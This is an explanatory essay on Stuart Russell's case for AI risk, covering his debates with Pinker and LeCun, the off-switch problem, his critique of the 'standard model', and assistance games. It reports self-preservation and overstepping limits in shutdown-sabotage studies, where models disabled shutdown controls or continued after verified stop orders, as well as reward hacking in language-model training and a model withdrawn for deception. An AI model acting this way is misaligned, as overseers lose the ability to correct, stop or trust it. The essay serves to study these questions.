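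Pinker made a related point in a June 2020 debate with Russell, published as the Future of Life Institute podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He said that much writing about superintelligence would read the same if you replaced the word with "magic". A real machine, he argued, would have to learn about the world by experiment, which takes time, and people are chaotic. Russell agreed that no machine could predict someone's life a century ahead. He had in mind something more like the position of a general who finds that the other side has anticipated every plan, which doesn't seem to require magic.

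### Wouldn't engineers add safeguards?

Pinker thought it bizarre to suppose that designers wouldn't build in safeguards. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), another Edge essay, he wrote that building a safe robot would take only the common sense that already goes into table saws and space heaters. In the 2020 debate he gave the example of a car, which designers equip with brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter instead of just making it go from A to B as fast as possible. He thought a machine that flooded a town to regulate the water behind a dam would be self-evidently unintelligent, and that nobody would put it in charge of anything.

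Russell called the distinction between having one goal and having many a red herring. A machine's goals, however many it has, together rank possible futures, and the important question is whether people would rank those futures the same way. An objective with a thousand terms could still omit a million others. For example, no list of human values mentions the color of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

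In the factory example, suppose the designer learns from the first disaster and tells the machine to maximize x times y. But the person also needs quiet, z, which has to come out of the same 10 units. The machine now sets x and y to 5 and z to 0, so the person's welfare, which is x times y times z, is still zero.

Pinker also expected engineers to test any system thoroughly before giving it control. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a bug in the multiplication circuitry. Testing a powerful machine would be much harder, because the result depends on how the whole world responds to it.

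Russell's case that nobody can write a complete objective is stronger than his critics' case against it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reach the same conclusion in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) by comparing reward functions with legal contracts, which almost never cover every eventuality. But contracts still work tolerably well, partly because people expect to renegotiate them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly found that a person does better if they can update the machine's objective as they go along. Somebody who checked the factory after every unit would see their welfare fall from 25 to 24 and could step in. This supports Pinker's picture of gradual progress, with people "wielding the screwdriver at every stage". An incomplete objective is therefore tolerable as long as people can revise it, which depends on how the machine responds when they try.

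### Why would a machine resist?

Pinker's best-known objection is that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and argues that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In his view, humans combine intelligence with a taste for dominance because natural selection made us compete for mates and resources, but nobody has to build a machine that way. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made a similar case with the neuroscientist Tony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do, and that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve.

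Russell agrees with nearly all of this. He too thinks that intelligence and goals are independent, an idea that he and Pinker both trace to David Hume. Pinker concludes that a clever machine needn't want power, while Russell concludes that it needn't care about people. Following Omohundro, Russell also argues that a machine will find survival and resources useful whatever its goals. His usual example is a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch the coffee. Researchers call aims like survival and acquiring resources *instrumental goals*.

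Pinker called the inference fallacious. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a bee dies when it stings you because it evolved to protect the colony. The iPhone is a weak example, since it doesn't choose actions by predicting their consequences. The bee is a better one, because it shows that survival isn't useful for every purpose. But Russell can accept it, since on his account a machine would also give up its existence if that served its objective better.

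LeCun and Russell argued the point on Facebook, under LeCun's post about the article. The Next Web (2019) reported on the exchange that October, and the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text. Russell described a tiny decision problem in which a robot earns reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. If the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 1 per cent chance of interfering, leaving the human alone has an expected value of 0.99 and pressing the button has an expected value of 1. The best policy is therefore to press the button, however small the chance of interference. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation", and it doesn't depend on the robot having any hatred or instinct.

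Zador questioned whether pressing the button was optimal. He argued that in the real world people would retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough for retaliation not to matter could put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he was describing the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Russell was right about the toy problem, but as Zador said, we can learn little from it about what a robot would do when attacking people is risky.

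LeCun answered more simply that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, and that warning against it was like warning that cars without brakes would cause deaths. In the coffee problem, a penalty of 0.5 for switching off the human is easily enough to deter the robot, because pressing the button is then worth only 0.5. But if the designer didn't anticipate that the robot could lock the human out of the kitchen instead, the penalty doesn't cover that.

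LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing click-throughs several years earlier. Russell seized on this, arguing that Facebook had stopped because click-throughs were the wrong objective, so intelligent people had in fact put a wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun thought this unremarkable, because the company had changed the objective after bad side effects emerged, as societies do with their laws.

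The Facebook case supports both Russell and LeCun, and it shows where they disagree. LeCun expects people to keep correcting machines and thinks this will be easier than correcting people, since engineers can rewrite a machine's objective directly. But Russell's slides include "goal integrity" among the instrumental goals. If the factory machine predicts that its owner will step in at x = 6, it has a reason to prevent that, because by its own measure 10 is better than 6. A social media algorithm can't make such a prediction. A much more capable system might, and the remedy that worked for Facebook could then fail, even though people would need it most in that case.

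Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested during the exchange that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing misalignment, while Russell was not. In October 2023 LeCun was still calling fears of extinction "preposterous", according to Business Insider's *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans* (2023). Alex Turner, who studies the mathematics of instrumental goals, often agreed with Russell and Bengio, but in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* he complained that "confusion hangs thick in the air".

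*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that survival may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve its goals as a whole. A robot that wants to fetch coffee, but wants even more to stop when told, does better by stopping. Russell's point that many goals amount to one ranking of futures doesn't answer this objection, because the ranking might put obedient shutdown near the top. His 2014 claim that any sufficiently capable system will want to survive is therefore too strong. The argument needs the premise that designers are likely to get the weight on obedience wrong, so it again depends on the difficulty of writing down what people want.

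Tests of AI agents now give some direct evidence. In 2025 Palisade Research found that language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in order to finish a task. *Existential Indifference* (2026) gives the highest rate as 97 per cent, under explicit instructions not to interfere. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that critics suspected conflicting instructions had merely confused the models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove such confusion by giving ten models realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 5.1 per cent of 1,680 runs. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the official route was blocked, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.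 In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted seven models partway through programming work and let them check that the order to stop was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of work, though one model reached 11.7 per cent on one set of tasks. Some carried on even after verifying the order, and a common explanation was that the task came first. Russell's premise predicts this behavior, but it is uncommon, and a model's stated reason may not be its real one. These results also don't show how a far more capable machine would behave.

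### Wouldn't it understand what we meant?

Brooks objected that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would also have to understand the problems it was causing people. Russell accepts that the machine may understand them. But if its best plan causes those problems, its objective must have left out something people value, and understanding the omission gives the machine no reason to care about it. Similarly, becoming a better driver doesn't make a self-driving car refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

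Neither Hume nor ordinary experience suggests that understanding a value is enough to make a machine adopt it. A con man may understand his victims' wishes better than they do without adopting them. Brooks's objection would succeed if understanding were enough. But understanding human values could still be very useful to a machine whose objective referred to what people want. Russell saw this early on, and his 2015 slides cite the vast record of human behavior, and of people's attitudes to it, as a reason for optimism. He also listed the difficulties: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ.

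### Is it too early to worry?

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Pinker wrote in 2015 that human-level AI was still 15 to 25 years away, "just as it always has been". MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* describes a dispute about expert surveys in which Oren Etzioni defined the foreseeable future as the next 25 years.

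Russell didn't claim that superintelligence was near. In 2020 he thought it would probably arrive by the end of the century, a more cautious forecast than most experts made. He argued that preparation takes time, and that nobody who saw an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start preparing. He thought the critics' comparison with Mars would be better if it described a plan to move the human race there without considering what anyone would breathe.

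The "moonshine" in Russell's title refers to a failed forecast. On 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as moonshine, and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Pinker replied to such arguments that experts have also wrongly predicted nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities. The anecdote shows that expert confidence is a poor reason to put off preparing for AI, though Pinker is right that it can't show when or whether AI will arrive.

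Pinker also objected to the low standard of proof. If extinction is so bad that even a minute probability of it seems to justify any expense, he argued, then we should also take precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. Russell answered that if we were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, somebody should ask whether it was a good idea. He conceded that he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because there would probably be early warnings, and people would either solve the problem or restrict the technology. But they could do that only if somebody had pointed out what might go wrong.

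LeCun's version of the objection was about method. He wrote in 2019 that until somebody had the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he and Russell were "arguing about the sex of angels". The worry was fair at the time, since research on an unknown technology can easily be wasted. It has less force now that companies sell agents that write and run software on their own. Russell's answer in 2019 didn't rely on any particular design. He said that the argument applies to any system that optimizes a fixed, known objective, which he thought covered nearly every existing AI system, and that people should stop building them that way.

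## The "standard model" of AI and the charge that it is flawed

In what Russell calls the *standard model* of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective, the machine optimizes it, and people judge the machine by how well it does so. Russell (2022) describes two common versions in *If We Succeed*. A search program gets a cost for each action and a test for whether it has reached its goal, and it looks for the series of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

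A machine can be uncertain about its objective and still fit the standard model. Suppose a route planner assigns equal probability to two possibilities: a driver minds a toll as much as 2 minutes of delay, or as much as 10. If the planner can never learn which is correct, its best policy is to treat the toll as a 6-minute delay, just as if someone had given it that number. Russell points out that uncertainty matters only when the machine can learn more about what people want while it is running, and he built his alternative on that possibility.

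### A fault in the definition of success

If a capable machine tends to ruin whatever its objective leaves out, a machine that is better at achieving its objective, which is how the standard model measures success, can do more harm. In *Human Compatible*, Russell writes that the problem is that researchers might succeed too well, rather than that they might build AI badly. He therefore blames the definition of success. We call people intelligent to the extent that we expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and AI researchers applied the same definition to machines. The definition is reasonable for people, whose objectives are their own, but a machine has only the objectives that people put into it, so it can satisfy the definition perfectly and be of no use to anyone.

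Russell makes the same complaint about four other fields. Control theorists, who design systems for machines such as jumbo jets and insulin pumps, minimize a cost function that usually measures how far the system strays from desired behavior. Operations researchers maximize a sum of rewards, statisticians minimize a loss function that penalizes errors, and economists design policies to maximize utility, welfare or profit. Russell says in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that these fields offer little guidance on how to identify the purposes we really desire.

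Russell gives an example from statistics. Programs that label photographs usually learn with a loss function that counts every mistake as equally bad. Suppose a program looks at a photograph of a person and gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.51 and "person" 0.49. If every mistake has a loss of 1, the program chooses "gorilla", because its expected loss is 0.49, compared with 0.51 for "person". If calling a person a gorilla has a loss of 1,000, the expected loss for "gorilla" rises to 490 and the program chooses "person". The arithmetic is right both times, but in the first case nobody had considered how bad each mistake would be. On his slides, Russell adds that the company then spends millions repairing a public relations disaster.

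### From Wiener to the "standard model"

Norbert Wiener had seen the difficulty by 1960. Arthur Samuel's program, which learned to play checkers far better than Samuel could, led Wiener to consider where such machines might take us. He warned that if we use a machine whose operation we can't effectively interfere with, we should first check whether "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He was worried about purposes that people could not correct in time.

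Russell often illustrates this warning with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that, including his food, drink and family. He also likes to say that in stories where someone gets three wishes, the third is always to undo the first two. The Midas story is a good example of an objective that is clear, sincerely meant and wrong, but it fits Wiener's condition less well, because in Ovid's version the god lets Midas wash the gift away in a river.

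Wiener's own remedy was foresight. In *AI*, slides that appear to date from 2016, Russell quotes him asking people to use their full imagination to examine where the new machines might lead, which Wiener thought "only partially achievable". Russell concluded that people should stop putting a definite purpose into the machine.

Russell had started moving toward this view in early 2015, when Edge published his answer to its annual question, about machines that think. Being better at making decisions, he wrote, "is not the same as making better decisions". A machine built to make paperclips might invent incredible technologies while converting the universe into paperclips, but its decisions would still be "just plain dumb". He imagined AI researchers replying that the decisions were great and only the utility function was wrong, which was not the AI system's fault. He questioned this, since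 people would certainly blame him if he behaved that way. He wrote that we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as how the world works. He supposed that asking the same of machines meant changing the goals of AI from pure intelligence to intelligence provably aligned with human values.

The same answer gives some evidence that Russell was too hard on economists. He criticizes economics, along with statistics and operations research, for taking the utility function as given from outside. But he also mentions that inverse reinforcement learning is related to methods economists already use to estimate people's preferences from their choices, so some economists did study where objectives come from. His criticism is fairer if it concerns the next step, when somebody gives the estimated preferences to an optimizer that treats them as settled.

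Russell made the charge several years before he named the approach the "standard model". His 2016 slides asked whether the field could change the way AI defines itself. In January, Russell (2017) listed the same five fields and said that they all assume utility to be "exogenously specified", or supplied from outside. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), slides posted that February, still has no label for the approach. The label appears in *Human Compatible*, published in October 2019, where he describes the general scheme and says he "will call" it the standard model, as people do when they introduce a term. Because books take months to produce, he may well have had the phrase in his draft by February, so 2019 is when it first appeared in print but perhaps not when he coined it. His slides from September 2020 combine the new name with the old wording, defining the standard model as machines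 that optimize an "exogenously specified" objective.

### The fourth edition

In the first chapter of the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Russell and Norvig write that the standard model has been a useful guide since the field began but is "probably not the right model in the long run". Russell is more critical when he writes alone. He calls it a dead end in *Human Compatible* and a mistake in *If We Succeed*.

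The textbook also suggests that the flaw caused little trouble for most of the field's history because researchers ran their systems in a lab or a simulator, where they could reset the system, fix a wrong objective and try again. In the real world, a system with a wrong objective does damage before anyone can correct it, and Russell and Norvig say that the damage grows with the system's intelligence. They call this difficulty the King Midas problem.

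The rest of the book has changed much less. On his February 2019 slides, Russell had contrasted the first three editions, where people give the machine its objective, with a fourth in which the machine would have to infer it. A few chapters of the published edition include early results on machines that infer their objectives. But Russell and Norvig admit that almost all of the book's technical material still reflects the standard model, because almost all research does. Students therefore learn at the start that the standard model is inadequate, then spend most of the book learning to use it. Russell and Norvig probably had little choice, since in 2020 there was not yet enough work on the alternative to fill a textbook.

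### Chess, routes and cars

Chess suits the standard model well because the rules define winning, so nobody has to guess at the objective. But Russell and Norvig point out that this holds only while the program is confined to the board. A program that could act beyond it might blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent was thinking, or seize extra computing power. All of this would make sense for a program whose sole objective is winning. People want more from a chess player than winning, but they could leave the rest out of the objective because the program could only move pieces.

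Russell made a similar point about a laboratory robot in an October 2026 interview with The Information, which the Ukrainian site InternetUA summarized in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). A robot that can only drive around the lab can safely take orders to go to the elevator or fetch a visitor, because people can foresee most of what it might do. So whether an objective is complete enough depends on what the machine can do.

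A route planner is as safe as a chess program when a person does the driving, because finding the shortest path is a well-defined problem and the driver can ignore the answer. If the planner also drives the car, someone has to tell it how to drive. Russell and Norvig consider the objective of reaching the destination safely. Driving always carries some risk of injury, so a car that put safety strictly first would stay in the garage.

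The designer therefore has to choose a penalty for injuries. Suppose a trip is worth 20 and carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury. If the penalty for an injury is 10 million, the expected penalty is 10 and the car sets out. If it is 30 million, the expected penalty is 30 and the car stays at home. The task doesn't determine the right penalty, and the designer must also choose penalties for annoying other drivers and shaking up the passenger. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Russell argues that nobody can include and correctly weight all the goals, exceptions and caveats. He expects the standard model to become less and less tenable as machines become able to do more. His argument can't be that it fails as soon as a machine leaves the lab, because people do build self-driving cars, with objectives that are presumably incomplete.

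### Clicks and preferences

Russell's usual example of a failure that has already happened is the recommender, the program that chooses what a social media user sees. According to *Human Compatible*, designers typically have it maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on an item. Russell says the program does this better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict than by learning what they like. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the program moves users towards the extremes. He lists the consequences as the resurgence of fascism, the dissolution of the social contract behind democracy, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, though he acknowledges that some people also contributed.

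A simple example shows how a program could have such an incentive. Suppose a user clicks on half of the moderate articles they are shown and 40 per cent of the extreme ones, but after being shown ten extreme articles, their tastes change and they click on 80 per cent of the extreme ones. Over 100 articles, showing only moderate ones earns an expected 50 clicks. Showing only extreme ones earns an expected 76, with 4 from the first ten articles and 72 from the other ninety.

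The example assumes that the program counts future clicks, because one that maximized only the chance of the next click would pick the moderate article every time. It also assumes that the articles change the user's tastes and that the program learns this. Russell presents all this as fact, but he supports it with plausible arguments rather than measurements. For example, he told the World Economic Forum (2022) that hundreds of nudges a day can move a person's beliefs and preferences a long way. A rise in extremism wouldn't prove the claim either, since it could have other causes, and a program that only learned what people already liked would also show extreme articles to extremists. A more informative test would randomly assign users to a feed ranked by clicks or a feed in date order and compare how their views changed.

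Russell can criticize the standard model without the stronger claim that recommenders change people's preferences. He only needs people to click on things they don't value. Facebook's decision to stop maximizing click-throughs is good evidence that they do, but not that the program changed anyone's preferences. If recommenders do change preferences, the problem is worse, because users' later satisfaction would no longer show that the objective was a good one. Russell concedes in *If We Succeed* that his own approach has a version of this problem, since a machine that tries to satisfy people might gradually make them easier to satisfy.

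### Is the objective really fixed?

Facebook's decision also supports an objection to the word "fixed". Engineers often revise objectives, so a company and its software together can behave quite differently from an optimizer with one unchangeable goal. Russell put a comic version of his exchange with LeCun about this on slides for his Berkeley students in 2021. The joke is a fair reply to the claim that competent engineers don't choose wrong objectives, but it doesn't address the objection that engineers correct the wrong objectives they choose.

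The textbook's point about deployment answers the objection better. However often people replace the objective, the machine treats the current one as final and optimizes it until the next revision. It has no reason to look for signs that the objective is wrong or to help an engineer change it. "Fixed" therefore describes how the machine treats its objective, and the objection shows only that this does little harm as long as people revise the objective quickly and the machine can't stop them.

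Russell adds in his 2021 slides that the agent "can be an entire distributed system". If Facebook's engineers count as part of the agent, then changing the program's objective is just another way for the company to pursue revenue, and the arrangement still fits the standard model. But then almost any business fits it too, and Russell's complaint is no longer specifically about AI.

### Language models

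Large language models also follow the standard model, though less obviously. Developers first train a network on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Then people typically rate its answers, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The first stage minimizes a loss function and the second maximizes a reward, and people choose both objectives in advance.

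The second stage can go wrong in the way Russell describes. Raters can reward only what looks good to them, so if a convincing wrong answer scores higher than an honest admission of ignorance, training favors the wrong answer. Researchers call it a *reward hack* when a model gets a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) credits Christiano with inventing this kind of training. It reports that he expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. A better grader is a better-specified objective, so Christiano's view is close to what Russell would predict.

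The standard model describes a language model less well once training is over. When a language model answers a question, it does not calculate which words will earn the highest rating, and it contains no explicit objective about the world. The user does supply a goal in the prompt, and *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) applies the Midas story to badly thought-out prompts. But language models usually follow the evident meaning of a clumsy request, whereas the god in the story granted Midas's wish literally.

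On the point about explicit objectives, Russell says in his 2021 slides that the agent need not represent its objective explicitly. In *Human Compatible* he describes how the bacterium *E. coli* finds glucose by swimming for longer when the concentration is rising and tumbling more when it is falling. It has no brain in which to represent a goal, but it makes sense to say that it seeks glucose. He also argues against leaving objectives out and letting the machine choose its own, because whatever criteria it used to choose would function as an objective, and people would still have to get them right.

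These replies show that a machine without an explicit objective can still be dangerous, but not that it pursues the objective its designers specified. In the bacterium's case, natural selection favored survival and reproduction but produced an organism that follows glucose. Russell notes that if every glucose trail led to phenol, which is poisonous to *E. coli*, the bacterium would keep following the trails.

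The same thing could happen to a robot that earns a reward for reaching the exit of a building. If the exit is always on the east side during training, the robot may learn to go east. It would then go the wrong way in a building with an exit on the west side, even though the reward function was correct. Unlike Midas, the designer asked for the right thing, but the machine learned to pursue something else. The charge against the standard model doesn't cover this fault, and a better objective wouldn't fix it.

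In 2022 Russell was still writing that the dangerous objectives would be ones "we ourselves have inserted". In 2023 he told CNN that nobody knew whether language models had learned internal goals. He went further in New Delhi in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026), saying that this survival instinct would give AI systems a reason to act pre-emptively against people if they faced a general threat.

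This argument about language models is new. Russell used to insist that a machine would tend to preserve itself without any instinct to do so, because it would need to survive to achieve a goal such as fetching the coffee. He now argues that a machine can pick up the tendency by learning from people, whatever its designers told it to do. Pinker and LeCun's argument that AI would lack such drives because it never had to evolve is less reassuring if the machine learns to imitate people, who did evolve.

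Russell had described a milder form of the problem years before in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. A robot that watches its owner make coffee should learn that the owner wants coffee, but "we do not want the robot to want coffee!" Training a model to continue human text does nothing to enforce that distinction. It remains uncertain how often such training gives a model a lasting goal rather than an ability to write like someone who has one.

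Russell also kept using the older explanation. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. "I think it's about time," Russell said. He then went through the standard model and King Midas again, InternetUA reports. He also said he regretted using the term "alignment" in 2014, because people took it to mean that the only solution was a machine that knew exactly what they wanted, which he considers unattainable.

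The King Midas comparison may fit GPT-6.1 Astra if training gave higher scores to deceptive answers. But the model could also have picked up deception from human writing, or learned a goal that happened to correlate with high scores. Only the first of these three explanations is a failure to specify the objective. For the other two, developers would have to find out what the model had learned.

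## Assistance games: machines that do not know the objective

Russell's alternative to the standard model grew out of work on simulated insects. In *Human Compatible*, he recalls that early in 1997 he and his colleagues Michael Dickinson and Bob Full wanted to train a simulated insect to move like real flies and cockroaches. Reinforcement learning requires a reward function, and they had no idea what flies and cockroaches maximize. While walking downhill to the supermarket, Russell noticed that the slope and the uneven paving were changing his gait. He realized that they had the problem backwards, because they already had the behavior and needed to find the reward that would explain it.

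Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He and Ng published the first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The economist Tom Sargent had studied a similar problem in the late 1970s, though Russell didn't know this at the time, and lecture slides from McGill University trace the history back to Kalman's 1964 work on control systems.

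### What behavior reveals

A program for inverse reinforcement learning can start with several possible reward functions and raise the probability of those that best explain what it observes. Russell's example has a robot, Robbie, trying to find out whether a human, Harriet, prefers aisle seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. Suppose Robbie starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that she cares about the aisle. If she cared, she would skip the map 20 per cent of the time, and if she didn't, 90 per cent. The probability that she cares therefore falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18 per cent.

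Behavior alone can't fully determine a person's reward function. A man who walks to the same café every morning may want the coffee, the warmth or the company. If we assume that someone is acting optimally, we learn only that their behavior earns at least as much reward as any alternative would. Ng and Russell described the full set of reward functions that meet this condition for a given behavior, and it always includes some useless ones. A reward of zero for everything qualifies, because then no behavior earns more than any other. Doubling every reward also leaves the same behavior optimal.

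Programs therefore need an extra rule for choosing among the candidate reward functions. One common rule, listed in the Indian Institute of Science's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to choose a reward function under which the observed behavior outscores the alternatives by a wide margin.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without identifying that standard. They and Adam Coates later used the technique to teach model helicopters aerobatics. The program inferred the paths that human pilots were trying to fly, then flew them better than the pilots, who react more slowly and make small mistakes. But if a robot can't tell whether the man wants coffee or warmth, it can't predict whether he will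 still want to go to the café when the heating there breaks down.

Most robots shouldn't adopt a person's reward function as their own, even if they infer it perfectly. A helicopter can take on its pilot's goals, but a household robot whose owner wants coffee shouldn't try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective that its owner gets what she wants, which it can infer from her behavior.

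A less obvious flaw in inverse reinforcement learning is that it assumes Harriet behaves as if nobody were watching. Suppose Robbie is learning surgery from her. The program assumes that everything she does is an efficient way to treat the patient. But a surgeon with a student in the room also explains each step, points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do if something went wrong. The program would misinterpret these actions because they are meant to teach the student, not treat the patient. A robot that silently watches an expert make coffee also never learns where she keeps the spare beans.

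### The cooperative version

Russell sketched a possible solution, called "cooperative IRL", on his 2015 slides. The machine would learn a reward function for several agents, chosen so that the *Nash equilibria* give humans the best payoff. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.) He also wanted the machine to be risk-averse, and asked how much people could lose if a machine of a given intelligence misestimated their payoff slightly. The slides contain no definition of the game and no results.

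Both came the next year from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell simplified the sketch by giving the human and the robot the same payoff. Their game, which Russell later renamed the assistance game, consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R;
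- a rule T that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, which stands for the human's preferences;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a probability distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

The game starts with a random draw of a state and a value of θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The robot's payoff is the human's reward, but its strategy can depend only on the states and actions it has seen, not on the reward. It therefore has to infer how well it is doing from what the human does.

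If the human teaches and the robot learns, they do so because it raises the payoff they share, since this definition requires neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the robot always has a fixed objective, to maximize the human's reward, but does not know what that reward is. An ordinary machine with a known objective is the special case in which P₀ assigns probability 1 to a single value of θ, so CHAI (2020) can describe the new model as strictly more general than the standard one.

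Alan Fern and colleagues had published part of the idea in 2014, describing an assistant that helps a person reach a goal it can't observe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own 2016 game. Fern's model makes the person part of the environment, whereas in the 2016 game she is a player who can choose her actions to inform the robot. Economists have also long studied how an employer can give an employee the right incentives, but the employee has desires of his own, whereas the robot only lacks knowledge of the person's objective.

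### Solving the game

Games where players cooperate but know different things are extremely hard to solve in general, because each player has to reason about everything the others might have seen. The assistance game is easier, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees everything both players see but doesn't know θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "make coffee if you prefer coffee, and tea if you prefer tea". This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, a problem in which a single decision-maker can't see the whole state and has to act on probabilities. Its hidden state is just the state of the world combined with θ, so 10 world states and 5 possible values of θ make 50 hidden states.

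The robot therefore does not need to keep the history of the game, because there is always an optimal pair of strategies that depends only on the current state and the probabilities the robot currently assigns to each value of θ.

But the number of rules the coordinator must choose from grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. If the human has 3 possible actions and θ has 5 possible values, there are 3⁵ = 243 rules. With 20 values there are about 3.5 billion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential growth, while keeping the solution optimal, by using the fact that the human, unlike the robot, has full information. The new method could solve larger games and did not have to assume that the human was perfectly rational.

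### Why the human should teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that behaving like an expert can be the wrong way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects an expert. They tested this with a simulated robot on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. During the first half of each game, a demonstrator steered the robot. The robot then started again from a random place and chose its own moves, using the reward function it had inferred. The value of each square depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map, and they tried 500 random sets of preferences.

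An expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned where that spot was and little else. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit other good areas too. The robot lost less reward after the instructive demonstrations, and its inferred reward function was closer to the true one. The difference was highly significant with both 3 and 10 features.

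Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach the robot rather than just perform the task. That is plausible, but both the demonstrator and the robot in their experiment were programs. The result shows that a person could gain by teaching this robot, but not whether people actually teach it.

### Paperclips and staples

The theorem's proof uses a small example, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible*. A paperclip is worth t dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − t. Harriet knows t, while Robbie initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Harriet goes first and makes 2 paperclips, 1 of each, or 2 staples. Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples.

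Suppose Harriet starts by acting as if she were alone. She makes 2 paperclips if t is above 0.5, 2 staples if it is below, and 1 of each only if it is exactly 0.5. When Robbie sees 2 paperclips, it infers that t is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. Its best reply is 90 paperclips, with an expected value of $67.50. When it sees 1 of each, it makes 50 of each, because they are worth $50 and 90 of either would be worth only $45.

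Once Robbie replies like this, Harriet can do better. Two paperclips now lead to a total of 2t + 90t = 92t, two staples lead to 92(1 − t), and one of each leads to 1 + 50 = 51. She should therefore make two paperclips only when 92t is greater than 51, or t is above about 0.554. By the same reasoning, she should make two staples only when t is below about 0.446. Robbie's inferences change slightly but its best replies don't, so neither has any reason to change again.

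| Value of t | Harriet makes | Robbie infers | Robbie makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.554 | 2 paperclips | t averages 0.777 | 90 paperclips |
| 0.446 to 0.554 | 1 of each | t averages 0.5 | 50 of each |
| Below 0.446 | 2 staples | t averages 0.223 | 90 staples |

On his 2019 slides, Russell works through the case where t is 0.49. On her own, Harriet would make 2 staples, worth $1.02, rather than one of each, worth $1.00. But if she gives up two cents by making one of each, Robbie makes 50 of each, worth $50, instead of 90 staples, worth $45.90. Her total is $51.00 instead of $46.92.

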